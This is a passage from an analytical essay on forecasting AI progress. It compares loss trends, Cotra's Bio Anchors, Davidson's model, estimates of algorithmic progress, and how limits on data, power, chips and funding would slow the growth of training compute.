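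Cotra and colleagues note that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, for the reason given above. It is harder to judge how far off the laws were. In the formula, the yearly fall in loss is proportional to both the distance from the floor and the yearly growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude. The distance only shrinks, so for loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute must grow more than seven times as fast. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing at the 1.2 orders of magnitude a year assumed earlier, its growth would have had to jump to more than 8 a year, which is impossible. Either OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing far more slowly than 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, or something changed that the formula holds constant.

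Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would settle much of this. If the loss is on the curve the law predicts for the compute OpenAI used, the law held and only the compute forecast was wrong. If the loss is below the curve, the recipe improved. Without the compute figures, outsiders have to guess from indirect evidence.

### Which factors the forecasts left out

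One possible explanation for the steeper slope is that OpenAI scaled up late. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at the same time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from that month in similar terms. If this is right, the old slope was unusually flat, and the new one partly reflects OpenAI catching up.

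Anthropic's loss record, which Kaplan published in December, gives this some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling earlier while OpenAI's stayed fairly flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. But a delay at OpenAI can't explain any acceleration at Anthropic, so the late scale-up is probably not the full explanation.

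A change in training data could also lower the loss without any extra compute. OpenAI's test consists of code, so putting more code into the training mix should improve the score, and Raschka mentions the share of code as the kind of unglamorous work that produces gains. Patel and Han compared their own models by benchmark scores rather than by loss on a fixed dataset because the models had trained on different data. The same objection applies to OpenAI's record, for the early models as much as the late ones.

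Measurement could explain some of the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o in 2024. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so a model of the same quality has a higher average loss per token. That would hide some progress before 2026 and exaggerate the break, but it wouldn't affect the fall since February. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact, but grants that the sample of test code is small.

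AI systems may also have sped up the research behind the new models. For a long-range forecast, this would be the most important omission because the speedup could compound. Nothing in the loss record separates this explanation from the others.

Which slope a forecaster should extend depends on the explanation for the 2026 pace. If that pace is the new normal, the slope is 0.156 a year, which would make perplexity 14% lower a year ahead. If 2026 was only catching up, the average over the whole record, about 0.05 a year, is a better guide and would make perplexity 5% lower. The original slope of 0.022 would make it 2% lower, but that slope is hard to justify unless the catching up also used up future gains.

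### When loss and ability part ways

Even a perfect forecast of loss would have predicted ability badly. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During that period, their time horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to more than two hours for GPT-5. Lorica (2026) gives a closer comparison in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Someone who forecast ability from loss in 2023, without accounting for reinforcement learning, would have predicted almost no progress.

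In 2026 the mismatch reversed. The loss fell much faster, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at the same time, Techkoll reports. Three METR researchers suggested a possible reason in a December note. Models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning, and improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. OpenAI's models may have gained mostly from this skill in the earlier years and mostly from lower loss in 2026. If so, the two kinds of improvement came at different times, so the trend in ability stayed smoother than the trend in either one.

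Release date predicts well in cases like this because it covers both causes, and the forecaster doesn't need to know which one is at work. A model with loss as its only input would have been wrong in both periods. A model with a term for each cause might do better than release date, but it would need an estimate of how much each contributes to ability, and METR's explanation is still a hypothesis.

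Release date can also hide differences between companies. After METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began that year, that the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no change in trend then, but their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic a year later. If so, each company sped up once, for the same reason, and a forecaster who sees two accelerations at the frontier would expect a third without much reason to.

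*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists further weaknesses of loss, including several that Pachocki had conceded. One is that nobody knows the floor, the E in the formula. Without it, a forecaster can't tell how much improvement is left or make the Direct Approach's conversion. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

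## Adding algorithmic progress

Forecasters who model the causes of AI progress, unlike those who predict from release dates, have to estimate how fast algorithms improve, and a wrong estimate can move the forecast by ten years or more. Ajeya Cotra got this rate wrong in her 2020 Bio Anchors report, although most of her other inputs were roughly right. Other people have since rebuilt and scored her model, so we can see how much that one error affected its forecast.

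### How Bio Anchors produces a date

Cotra asked when an AI project could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies together would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, then how much a project could buy in each later year. The forecast date is the first year when a project could buy enough.

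Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the human brain as a guide. Her main estimate multiplies three quantities:

training compute = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of operations the model performs to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. Cotra's central guess was 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain. K × P^α is the number of training examples needed by a model with P adjustable weights, according to a scaling law. She put P at about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A horizon of about one word may be enough to learn grammatical English, but some abilities may need years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and a horizon a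 thousand times longer needs a thousand times the compute.

She therefore used three ranges for the horizon, and added three other comparisons with biology. Epoch AI's summary gives these weights and medians:

| Anchor | Basis | Weight | Median operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10^28 |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 15% | 10^32 |
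| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10^33 |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 20% | 10^37 |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 |
| None of these | Every anchor is far too low | 10% | – |

To estimate how much compute would be affordable, Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Cotra also capped the total improvement in prices and algorithms.

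If the medium-horizon anchor's requirement halves every two years, it falls from 3 × 10^34 operations in 2020 to about 5 × 10^33 in 2025. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists Cotra's 2022 figure for chips, 3.8 × 10^18 operations per dollar in 2025, so $1 billion buys about 4 × 10^27. The gap is a little over six orders of magnitude. Cheaper chips close 0.12 of an order of magnitude a year, higher spending 0.15 and better algorithms 0.15. At 0.42 a year in total, the gap closes in about 15 years, around 2040.

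Combining all the anchors by weight gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. Her evidence came mostly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the 2012 model. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed a slower gain of 1.2 to 1.4 times a year. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like image recognition but not at a transformative model, which might also need progress on several separate problems.

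### What Davidson's model added

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had also published Cotra's, kept her estimates of the compute required and changed how fast compute arrives. He used the formula

effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

In Bio Anchors, each input follows a path that Cotra set in advance. Davidson made software and chips depend on research effort, which grows as companies invest more and as AI takes over research tasks. He also allowed for higher spending on the largest training run, and for companies automating work sooner by using enormous amounts of compute to run their AI systems. Together these changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

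Much of the extra detail concerns how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this would require four more orders of magnitude of effective compute. In his full model, the transition takes about 12 years with only human investment and about five when AI helps with research. But AI's help had barely begun to affect progress by 2025, so it can't explain why progress in the early 2020s was faster than both forecasts predicted.

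### Scoring the inputs

Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares the forecast inputs with what happened, using John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model and data from Epoch AI. The table gives yearly multiples. The compute forecast is implied by the other two.

| Input | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8 | 3.6 |
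| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, but they left out the growing length of training runs. That omission probably explains most of their error on compute, which was about 0.11 orders of magnitude a year. Their error on algorithms was 0.36, more than three times as large.

A simplified version of Bio Anchors shows how this changes the forecast date. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. Suppose a transformative model needs 10^35 with 2020 methods, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, it closes the gap in 21.6 years, around 2042. If it grows 10.7 times a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, it closes the gap in 11.7 years, around 2032.

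| Compute growth | Algorithmic progress | Effective compute | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (forecast) | 1.3 (forecast) | 3.6 | 2042 |
| 3.6 (actual) | Left out | 3.6 | 2042 |
| 3.6 (actual) | 1.3 (forecast) | 4.7 | 2038 |
| 2.8 (forecast) | 3.0 (actual) | 8.3 | 2033 |
| 3.6 (actual) | 3.0 (actual) | 10.7 | 2032 |

Compute alone happened to grow as fast as Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow. A forecaster who knew the true growth of compute but left out algorithms would therefore have made the same ten-year error as one who used Cotra and Davidson's inputs. Adding algorithmic progress of 1.3 times a year to the correct compute figure moves the forecast in the right direction, but removes only four of the ten years of error.

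The figures 2.5 and 12 sometimes appear in place of 3.6 and 10.7. The 12 comes from assuming that compute grew at least fourfold a year instead of 3.6-fold, which moves the illustrative date by only about a year, to 2031. The 2.5 is the growth rate in the original settings of the interactive version of Davidson's model, and it would move the date from 2042 to 2050. But neither Cotra nor Davidson assumed a constant rate. In the medium-horizon example above, effective compute grows about 2.6-fold a year after 2025. In Davidson's simplest calculation, it grows fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold later, when the largest training run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's AI chips. So 3.6 is probably closer to what they expected for the early 2020s, and 2.5 to what they expected afterwards.

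Crox also put the corrected inputs into the interactive model, whose original settings gave full automation of the economy around 2040. Faster growth in compute and algorithms alone moved this to late 2034. Crox then guessed that the best AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 operations. That change alone moved the date to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and Crox's overall estimate was 2030, to allow for compute growth slowing as training runs become too expensive. Alexander attributes the 2030 date to the corrected growth rates, but they account for only about half of the change. The rest depends on the 2.5% guess, which is much less certain than the growth rates.

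### Why the algorithms estimate was so low

Cotra reasoned that progress on a narrow test would overstate progress in general. Alexander cites later research showing that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and is faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have room to improve. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. If this is right, Cotra should have raised the 1.7 instead of lowering it. Leaving it alone would have removed about a third of the error.

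In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, about some of Cotra's inputs. They did a little better on algorithms and much worse on the date. Hadshar reports that their median forecasts implied the compute needed for a fixed image-recognition score would halve every 1.6 years, a gain of about 1.5 times a year. But they expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. They also expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and actual spending had passed that by July 2023. Their inputs, combined with Cotra's requirements, gave a median date of about 2090.

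Both cases show the danger of using a single number for an input that nobody has studied closely. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, also criticised her model for using fixed values instead of distributions. In the 12-order example, if compute grows as forecast, the date is 2043 when algorithms improve 1.2-fold a year and 2033 when they improve 3-fold. Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

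Most of the method's assumptions did little harm, although failures like this are often blamed on complexity. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, a mostly favourable summary, counts the many assumptions against the method. But according to Alexander, removing every anchor except the human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The blogger nostalgebraist came closer to the problem when he pointed out early on that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two parameters. His main example was Moore's law, and he mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

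### Aschenbrenner's extrapolation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the same two quantities without biological anchors in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that compute and algorithms were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year, and extended both trends. He compared the result with the jump in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and concluded that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He also expected gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use tools and work on longer tasks.

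Aschenbrenner's two trends together give tenfold growth a year, close to the 10.7 in Alexander's comparison. Nathan Delisle checked the arithmetic a year later and found the pace roughly supported, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend line. Investment has exceeded Aschenbrenner's projection, but Jamie Harris's March 2026 evaluation found AI revenue well behind it. Comparing his accuracy with Cotra's isn't fair, since he had four more years of data, and his forecast for 2027 can't be fully checked for another year.

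The two methods respond differently to an error in the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a forecaster predicts the time horizon from effective compute, and the horizon has been doubling every seven months, or 1.7 times a year. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, each order of magnitude corresponds to about 3.1 doublings. If it grows 10.7-fold, each corresponds to about 1.7. The forecast for next year is 1.7 doublings in both cases, because the conversion from effective compute to time horizon was fitted to the same data, so the error cancels out.

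Aschenbrenner's comparison with earlier GPT models has some of this protection. Cotra's estimate of about 10^35 doesn't, because she based it on neuroscience and evolution, and no past data on AI could correct it. The protection also disappears if compute and algorithms stop growing together.

Aschenbrenner wrongly expected open models to fade as the leading American companies kept their algorithms secret. By 2026, the best open-weight models were only months behind those companies' models.

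### Breakthroughs and steady gains

Cotra distinguished incremental improvement from a breakthrough that would make it feasible to train a transformative model when it had been impossible, and she based her halving times on evidence about incremental improvement. But progress in language models suggests that steady gains can come from a few large discoveries. According to an extrapolation that Epoch AI describes, based on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a modern Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is over 20,000 times as efficient as an older type called an LSTM when both train with 10^23 operations. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the switch to the Transformer and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text.

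Both changes help more as training runs grow. In the experiments, the modern network was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. As companies scale up, a single discovery can therefore look like years of steady progress. The 20,000 figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates to 10^23 operations, more than five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

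This affects the spread of a forecast more than its centre. Suppose discoveries this large arrive at random, on average twice in eight years. The expected number over the next four years is then one, which is already built into a trend line. But there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more, so the range around the line should be wide. The rate itself is also very uncertain, because it is estimated from only two events.

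Breakthroughs may also become rarer if compute growth slows. Researchers at the University of Chicago, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reviewed past advances and found that developing and validating the largest ones took a lot of compute.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection to Bio Anchors. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm that no multiplier on compute could represent, much as engineers could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920. He also argued that if deep learning would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. A new paradigm can bring the date forward but can hardly delay it, since researchers can carry on with the old methods. A forecast that leaves out paradigm shifts should therefore be too late on average.

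Cotra had partly anticipated this. According to Epoch AI's summary, she thought her model gave too little probability to transformative AI in the long run, because researchers would probably find other routes by then. She also thought it gave too much to early dates, because of unforeseen bottlenecks.

Alexander judged that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind had happened by February 2026. Scaling laws had mostly held. He did not count the reasoning models behind the 2024 trend break as a new paradigm, and thought their effect was probably too small to matter on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude. An estimate in Epoch AI's table supports him on the size of the effect. By that estimate, the first reasoning models gained about a factor of ten in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests, or roughly one year of growth in effective compute.

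Yudkowsky was still right that the dates would be earlier than Bio Anchors suggested. Someone who had shifted Cotra's median earlier in 2020 to allow for a new paradigm would have come closer to current forecasts, even though the paradigm didn't arrive. But the adjustment would have helped by offsetting an unrelated error in the steady rate, so its success would be a poor reason to trust it next time.

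### Tasks AI cannot do yet

Breakthroughs can also change which tasks belong in the forecast. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do at a minimal level. He argues that it misleads about tasks AI can't do at all, because those tasks have no trend to extend and forecasters tend to imagine a better version of current systems.

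Erdil offers several examples. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne tied automation to whether a programmer could write explicit rules for a task, shortly before deep learning made this unnecessary for many tasks. In 2016 Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that left out programming, mathematics, question answering and image generation. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on economic output at 0.7% over ten years. One step in his estimate was that language models could affect about 20% of tasks and that automating 23% of those would be profitable, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for "LLMs, but better", but not for whatever AI becomes in ten years.

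Erdil chose these failures with hindsight, and none of them is a fitted trend with a backtest. They are still good evidence that lists of current abilities go out of date quickly. Today's equivalent might be designing new AI evaluations, and we can't predict when AI will be able to do that from a time horizon measured on programming tasks.

Erdil uses the brain, rather than a trend, as proof that a good enough learning algorithm exists, and asks how much computation it might take to find one. He estimates that the search has used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations so far, and that evolution could have used at most 10^45. If the search is now at 10^30, the amount needed is equally likely to fall anywhere from there to 10^45 on a logarithmic scale, and the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is about 3 in 15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% to account for doubts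 about the model, but adds that the true figure should be significantly higher because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If 10^37 operations were certain to be enough, the chance before halving would be 3 in 7, or 43%. Erdil's method can include a breakthrough that a trend line leaves out, but it doesn't give a precise date for one. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil used a similar argument, based only on an estimate of the brain's speed and Moore's law, to predict human-level AI in 2029. His prediction now looks much closer to correct than Cotra's far more careful forecast, but it is only one success, and luck could have played a large part.

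### How far current estimates disagree

The 3.0 in Alexander's comparison is uncertain. Its best-known source is a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI gives the estimate's 95% interval as 1.5 to 64 times a year. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 do not narrow that range much.

At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer itself, total less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. It counts better data, longer inputs and more efficient use of chips separately. The essay attributes the threefold figure mostly to older discoveries that give a bigger advantage at larger scale, which the method behind that figure counts as new progress.

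The same essay checks real costs using nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat cost $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. The essay attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100, or about 1.9 times a year, includes gains from both algorithms and data. The split between them is a guess, but the total is based on actual training costs.

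Lifland (2025) gives a middle estimate in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*. He combined several kinds of evidence into a figure of about 4 times a year, then raised it to 6.3 to allow for improvements that help more at larger scale, though he was highly uncertain about this adjustment. Epoch AI's best guess of 10 times a year includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

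The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each level of ability, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a trend line. The median rate across levels was 16× a year, and a mean weighted by his own judgement was 60×. He expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that a few inefficient models that used huge amounts of compute were driving the result, but withdrew the objection after seeing how the estimates changed when Scher left out one model at a time.

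Scher measures catch-up, or how little compute a later developer needs to match an existing ability. Developers can catch up partly by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is not possible at the frontier. His rate may therefore be right for the spread of existing abilities but too high for new ones. The table applies each estimate to the 12-order example, with compute growing 3.6-fold a year.

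| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core algorithms since 2018 | 1.3 | 2038 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 2032 |
| Lifland | Algorithms and data | 6.3 | 2029 |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10 | 2028 |
| MIRI, expected for 2026 | Catch-up | 20 | 2026 |
| MIRI, weighted mean | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60 | 2025 |

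In the lowest row, the gap closes in early 2025, but no transformative model arrived then. Either that rate doesn't apply to the whole period since 2020, or the requirement was higher than 10^35. The rate and the requirement together have to fit what has already happened, so a forecaster shouldn't combine the highest published rate from one source with a low requirement from another. Epoch AI's 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year gives dates from 2034 back to 2025, and a forecaster can already rule out the earliest of those dates for this requirement.

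## Adding limits on data, power and money

The dates in the last table depend on the assumption that training compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year. Ten years at that pace would multiply it by more than 350,000, so at some point companies will run short of text, electricity, chips or money. But forecasters still have to guess when that will happen and how it will affect the trend.

### What a limit does to a straight line

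On a logarithmic scale, anything that grows by the same percentage every year is a straight line. If training compute grows fourfold a year, its line rises by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year.

A ceiling makes the line go flat. The line is so steep that the ceiling's height has little effect on when the line reaches it, and a ceiling ten times higher delays that date by just 1.7 years. But the line never reaches milestones above the ceiling, so the forecaster needs to be right that the ceiling exists.

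A limit can also slow growth without stopping it, which bends the line to a gentler slope. The delay to a milestone then depends on how far past the bend it lies:

delay = orders of magnitude past the bend × (1 ÷ new growth rate − 1 ÷ old growth rate)

If growth slows from 0.6 to 0.3 orders of magnitude per year, a milestone one order of magnitude beyond the point where it slows comes 1.7 years late, and a milestone three orders beyond that point comes five years late.

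A shortage may instead raise the cost of an input until somebody finds a substitute. Progress then slows for a while before returning to its old rate. Two years at half speed would delay every later milestone by one year. If the substitute is better than the original, progress can end up ahead of the old trend.

All these lines are identical until the limit takes effect, so past data can't show which one to draw.

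### Running out of text

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. In November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues compared the growth of training sets with the amount of text in existence in *Will we run out of ML data?* They projected demand both from past growth in training sets and from the compute they expected companies to have. By either method, models would use up the stock of high-quality English text in 2024, with a 90% interval that ended before 2026. Low-quality text would last until 2032 or 2040, depending on the method.

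Many people mistook this for a predicted date of a slowdown. Villalobos and colleagues called their scenario unrealistic because its assumptions allowed for no major innovation in data efficiency. In a poll of their own team, the average estimate was about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

In 2024 Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published a new version, *Will we run out of data?* They estimated that the indexed web holds roughly 440 trillion tokens of text, by multiplying about 250 billion pages by 7,000 bytes a page and a quarter of a token per byte. Their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, has a median of 510 trillion. They judged that only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough for training, but that training on the same text several times can have the same effect as having up to five times as much. These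 adjustments give an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so they would use up the stock around 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

Epoch AI, in a summary with the same title, gives two reasons for the later date. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web text can train a model better than books and scientific papers, which made the usable stock five times larger. They had also found that training on the same text several times does little harm, which added a factor of two to five. The new estimate of the stock was 30 times the 2022 estimate of about 10 trillion tokens. At 2.4-fold growth a year, a factor of 30 takes 3.9 years, which accounts for the whole move from 2024 to 2028.

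The forecast of demand was good. In 2024, on schedule, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the supply of high-quality text in the 2022 estimate. The forecasters were wrong about which text counted as usable, and researchers had a strong reason to work on that question as good text became scarce.

Errors in the estimated stock of text have fairly little effect on the 2028 date. The 90% interval for the stock spans a factor of ten, but demand grows that much in only 2.6 years. *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (2025) describes how website owners are also shrinking the stock by blocking the programs that collect text, but even if they removed half of it, the date would move by less than a year. Developers' choices affect the date about as much. They often train a small model on more text than the scaling law recommends, because small models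 are cheaper to run. According to Epoch AI, doing this to a modest degree brings the date forward to 2027, and doing it to an extreme degree brings it forward to 2025.

Progress also doesn't stop when the text runs out. In the scaling law, the data term, B ÷ D^β, stays fixed, but the model-size term, A ÷ N^α, can still fall. Epoch AI calculated that a developer who keeps training larger models on the same 300 trillion tokens could gain the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before reaching a plateau.

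Developers also looked for substitutes. Paying people to write more is impractical at this scale, because ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's models were reportedly already writing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether such synthetic text is useful for training. Models trained repeatedly on model output can become more uniform and less realistic, but training on synthetic data had worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answer.

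Developers soon put most of their effort there, using reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, describes this as using compute to generate the data. A model produces many attempts at a problem, a program marks them, and the model learns from the marks, so developers need far less new human material for each unit of compute. This partly eased the data shortage but increased demand for chips. Generated data may only partly replace human text, though, because human text is hardest to replace for tasks whose answers a program can't check.

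### The "wall" of late 2024

By the end of 2024, press reports and some researchers were suggesting that bigger pretraining runs brought smaller gains and that scaling had hit a wall. OpenAI's pretraining loss was indeed nearly flat at the time, though perhaps partly because OpenAI was late to scale up.

As a forecast of ability, the claim failed badly. In March 2025, the best time horizon was about one hour. If a forecaster had allowed for the wall by lengthening METR's doubling time from seven months to fourteen, they would have predicted 2.7 hours for November 2026. The unadjusted trend gives 7.2 hours, and METR's estimate was up to 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks. Measured in doublings, the adjusted forecast has about three times the squared error of the unadjusted one. People who believed in the wall were looking at pretraining, but the gains had moved to reinforcement learning,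 which had barely begun to use the compute available to it.

### Power, chips and money

Limits on hardware are easier to calculate than limits on data because engineers know how much electricity a chip uses and how long a power station takes to build. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030. Training GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and if the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, they would reach about 2 × 10^29 in 2030.

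| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency, the unavoidable delay while signals pass through a network and back, limits how many training steps fit into a few months. Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations were probably feasible, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips.

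The power estimate leaves less room than its wide ranges suggest. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts. A run in 2030 would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected better chips, simpler arithmetic and longer training to make it 24 times as power-efficient, so it would need about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts. American data centres might grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts. Other uses would take 60, and the company with the largest share might put about a quarter of the remaining 30, or 8 gigawatts, into a single run. Epoch AI assumed that other uses grow 8% a year. If they grew 11%, the top of the range of forecasts it cites, only 5.4 gigawatts would be available for the run, less than it needs.

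Such a shortfall would hardly show at first, since the gap between 5.4 and 6 gigawatts is about one month of growth in training compute, but the later effect is much larger. On Epoch AI's figures, the power capacity of AI data centres can grow about 47% a year and chips get 28% more efficient each year. Once power becomes the limit, training compute can therefore grow only about 1.9-fold a year instead of fourfold, unless training runs also get longer. A forecast should treat power as slowing growth rather than stopping it. A company willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could avoid even that slowdown within three to five years, and Epoch AI put the cost of the power infrastructure at only about 40% of the cost of the chips.

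*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, reached much the same conclusion a year later. If current trends continue, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of those of 2025, in clusters costing about $200 billion. Epoch AI saw no single compelling reason for the trend to break before then. Its *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

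Two growth rates in *AI in 2030* can't both last, however. Training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 2.3-fold, so each new run has to use a larger share of the chips. In 2025 the largest runs used about 2.5% of the stock. At those rates the share reaches 25% between late 2028 and late 2029, and one company seems unlikely to get much more than that. After that, training runs can grow only as fast as the stock of chips.

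Money might slow the growth of compute sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) notes that investors don't want to stake a trillion dollars on untested returns. They pay for one expansion, see what it earns and then pay for the next, and each expansion takes longer to build. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting.

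OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and was growing it 2.2-fold a year, a rate that would bring it to a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI's date is five years later, about 2035, because each expansion brings an extra wait and the waits accumulate. If OpenAI expands once a year by a factor of 2.2, for example, the extra waits are about 0.3, 0.7, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.7 years, which add up to about five. A single extra wait for the whole increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude would add only about two years. The effect might be only half as large, according to the essay.

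There was no sign of a slowdown in late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These figures hardly test the lead-time forecast, because the first extra waits it predicts are only a few months long. The order of the limits may also have changed. Epoch AI expected power to limit growth before chips did, but its November 2026 overview of AI chips reports that demand for chips still exceeds supply.

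### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Slower growth in compute would presumably slow the growth of AI abilities. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker model the time horizon's growth rate as proportional to that of compute, which requires the horizon to be a power of effective compute.

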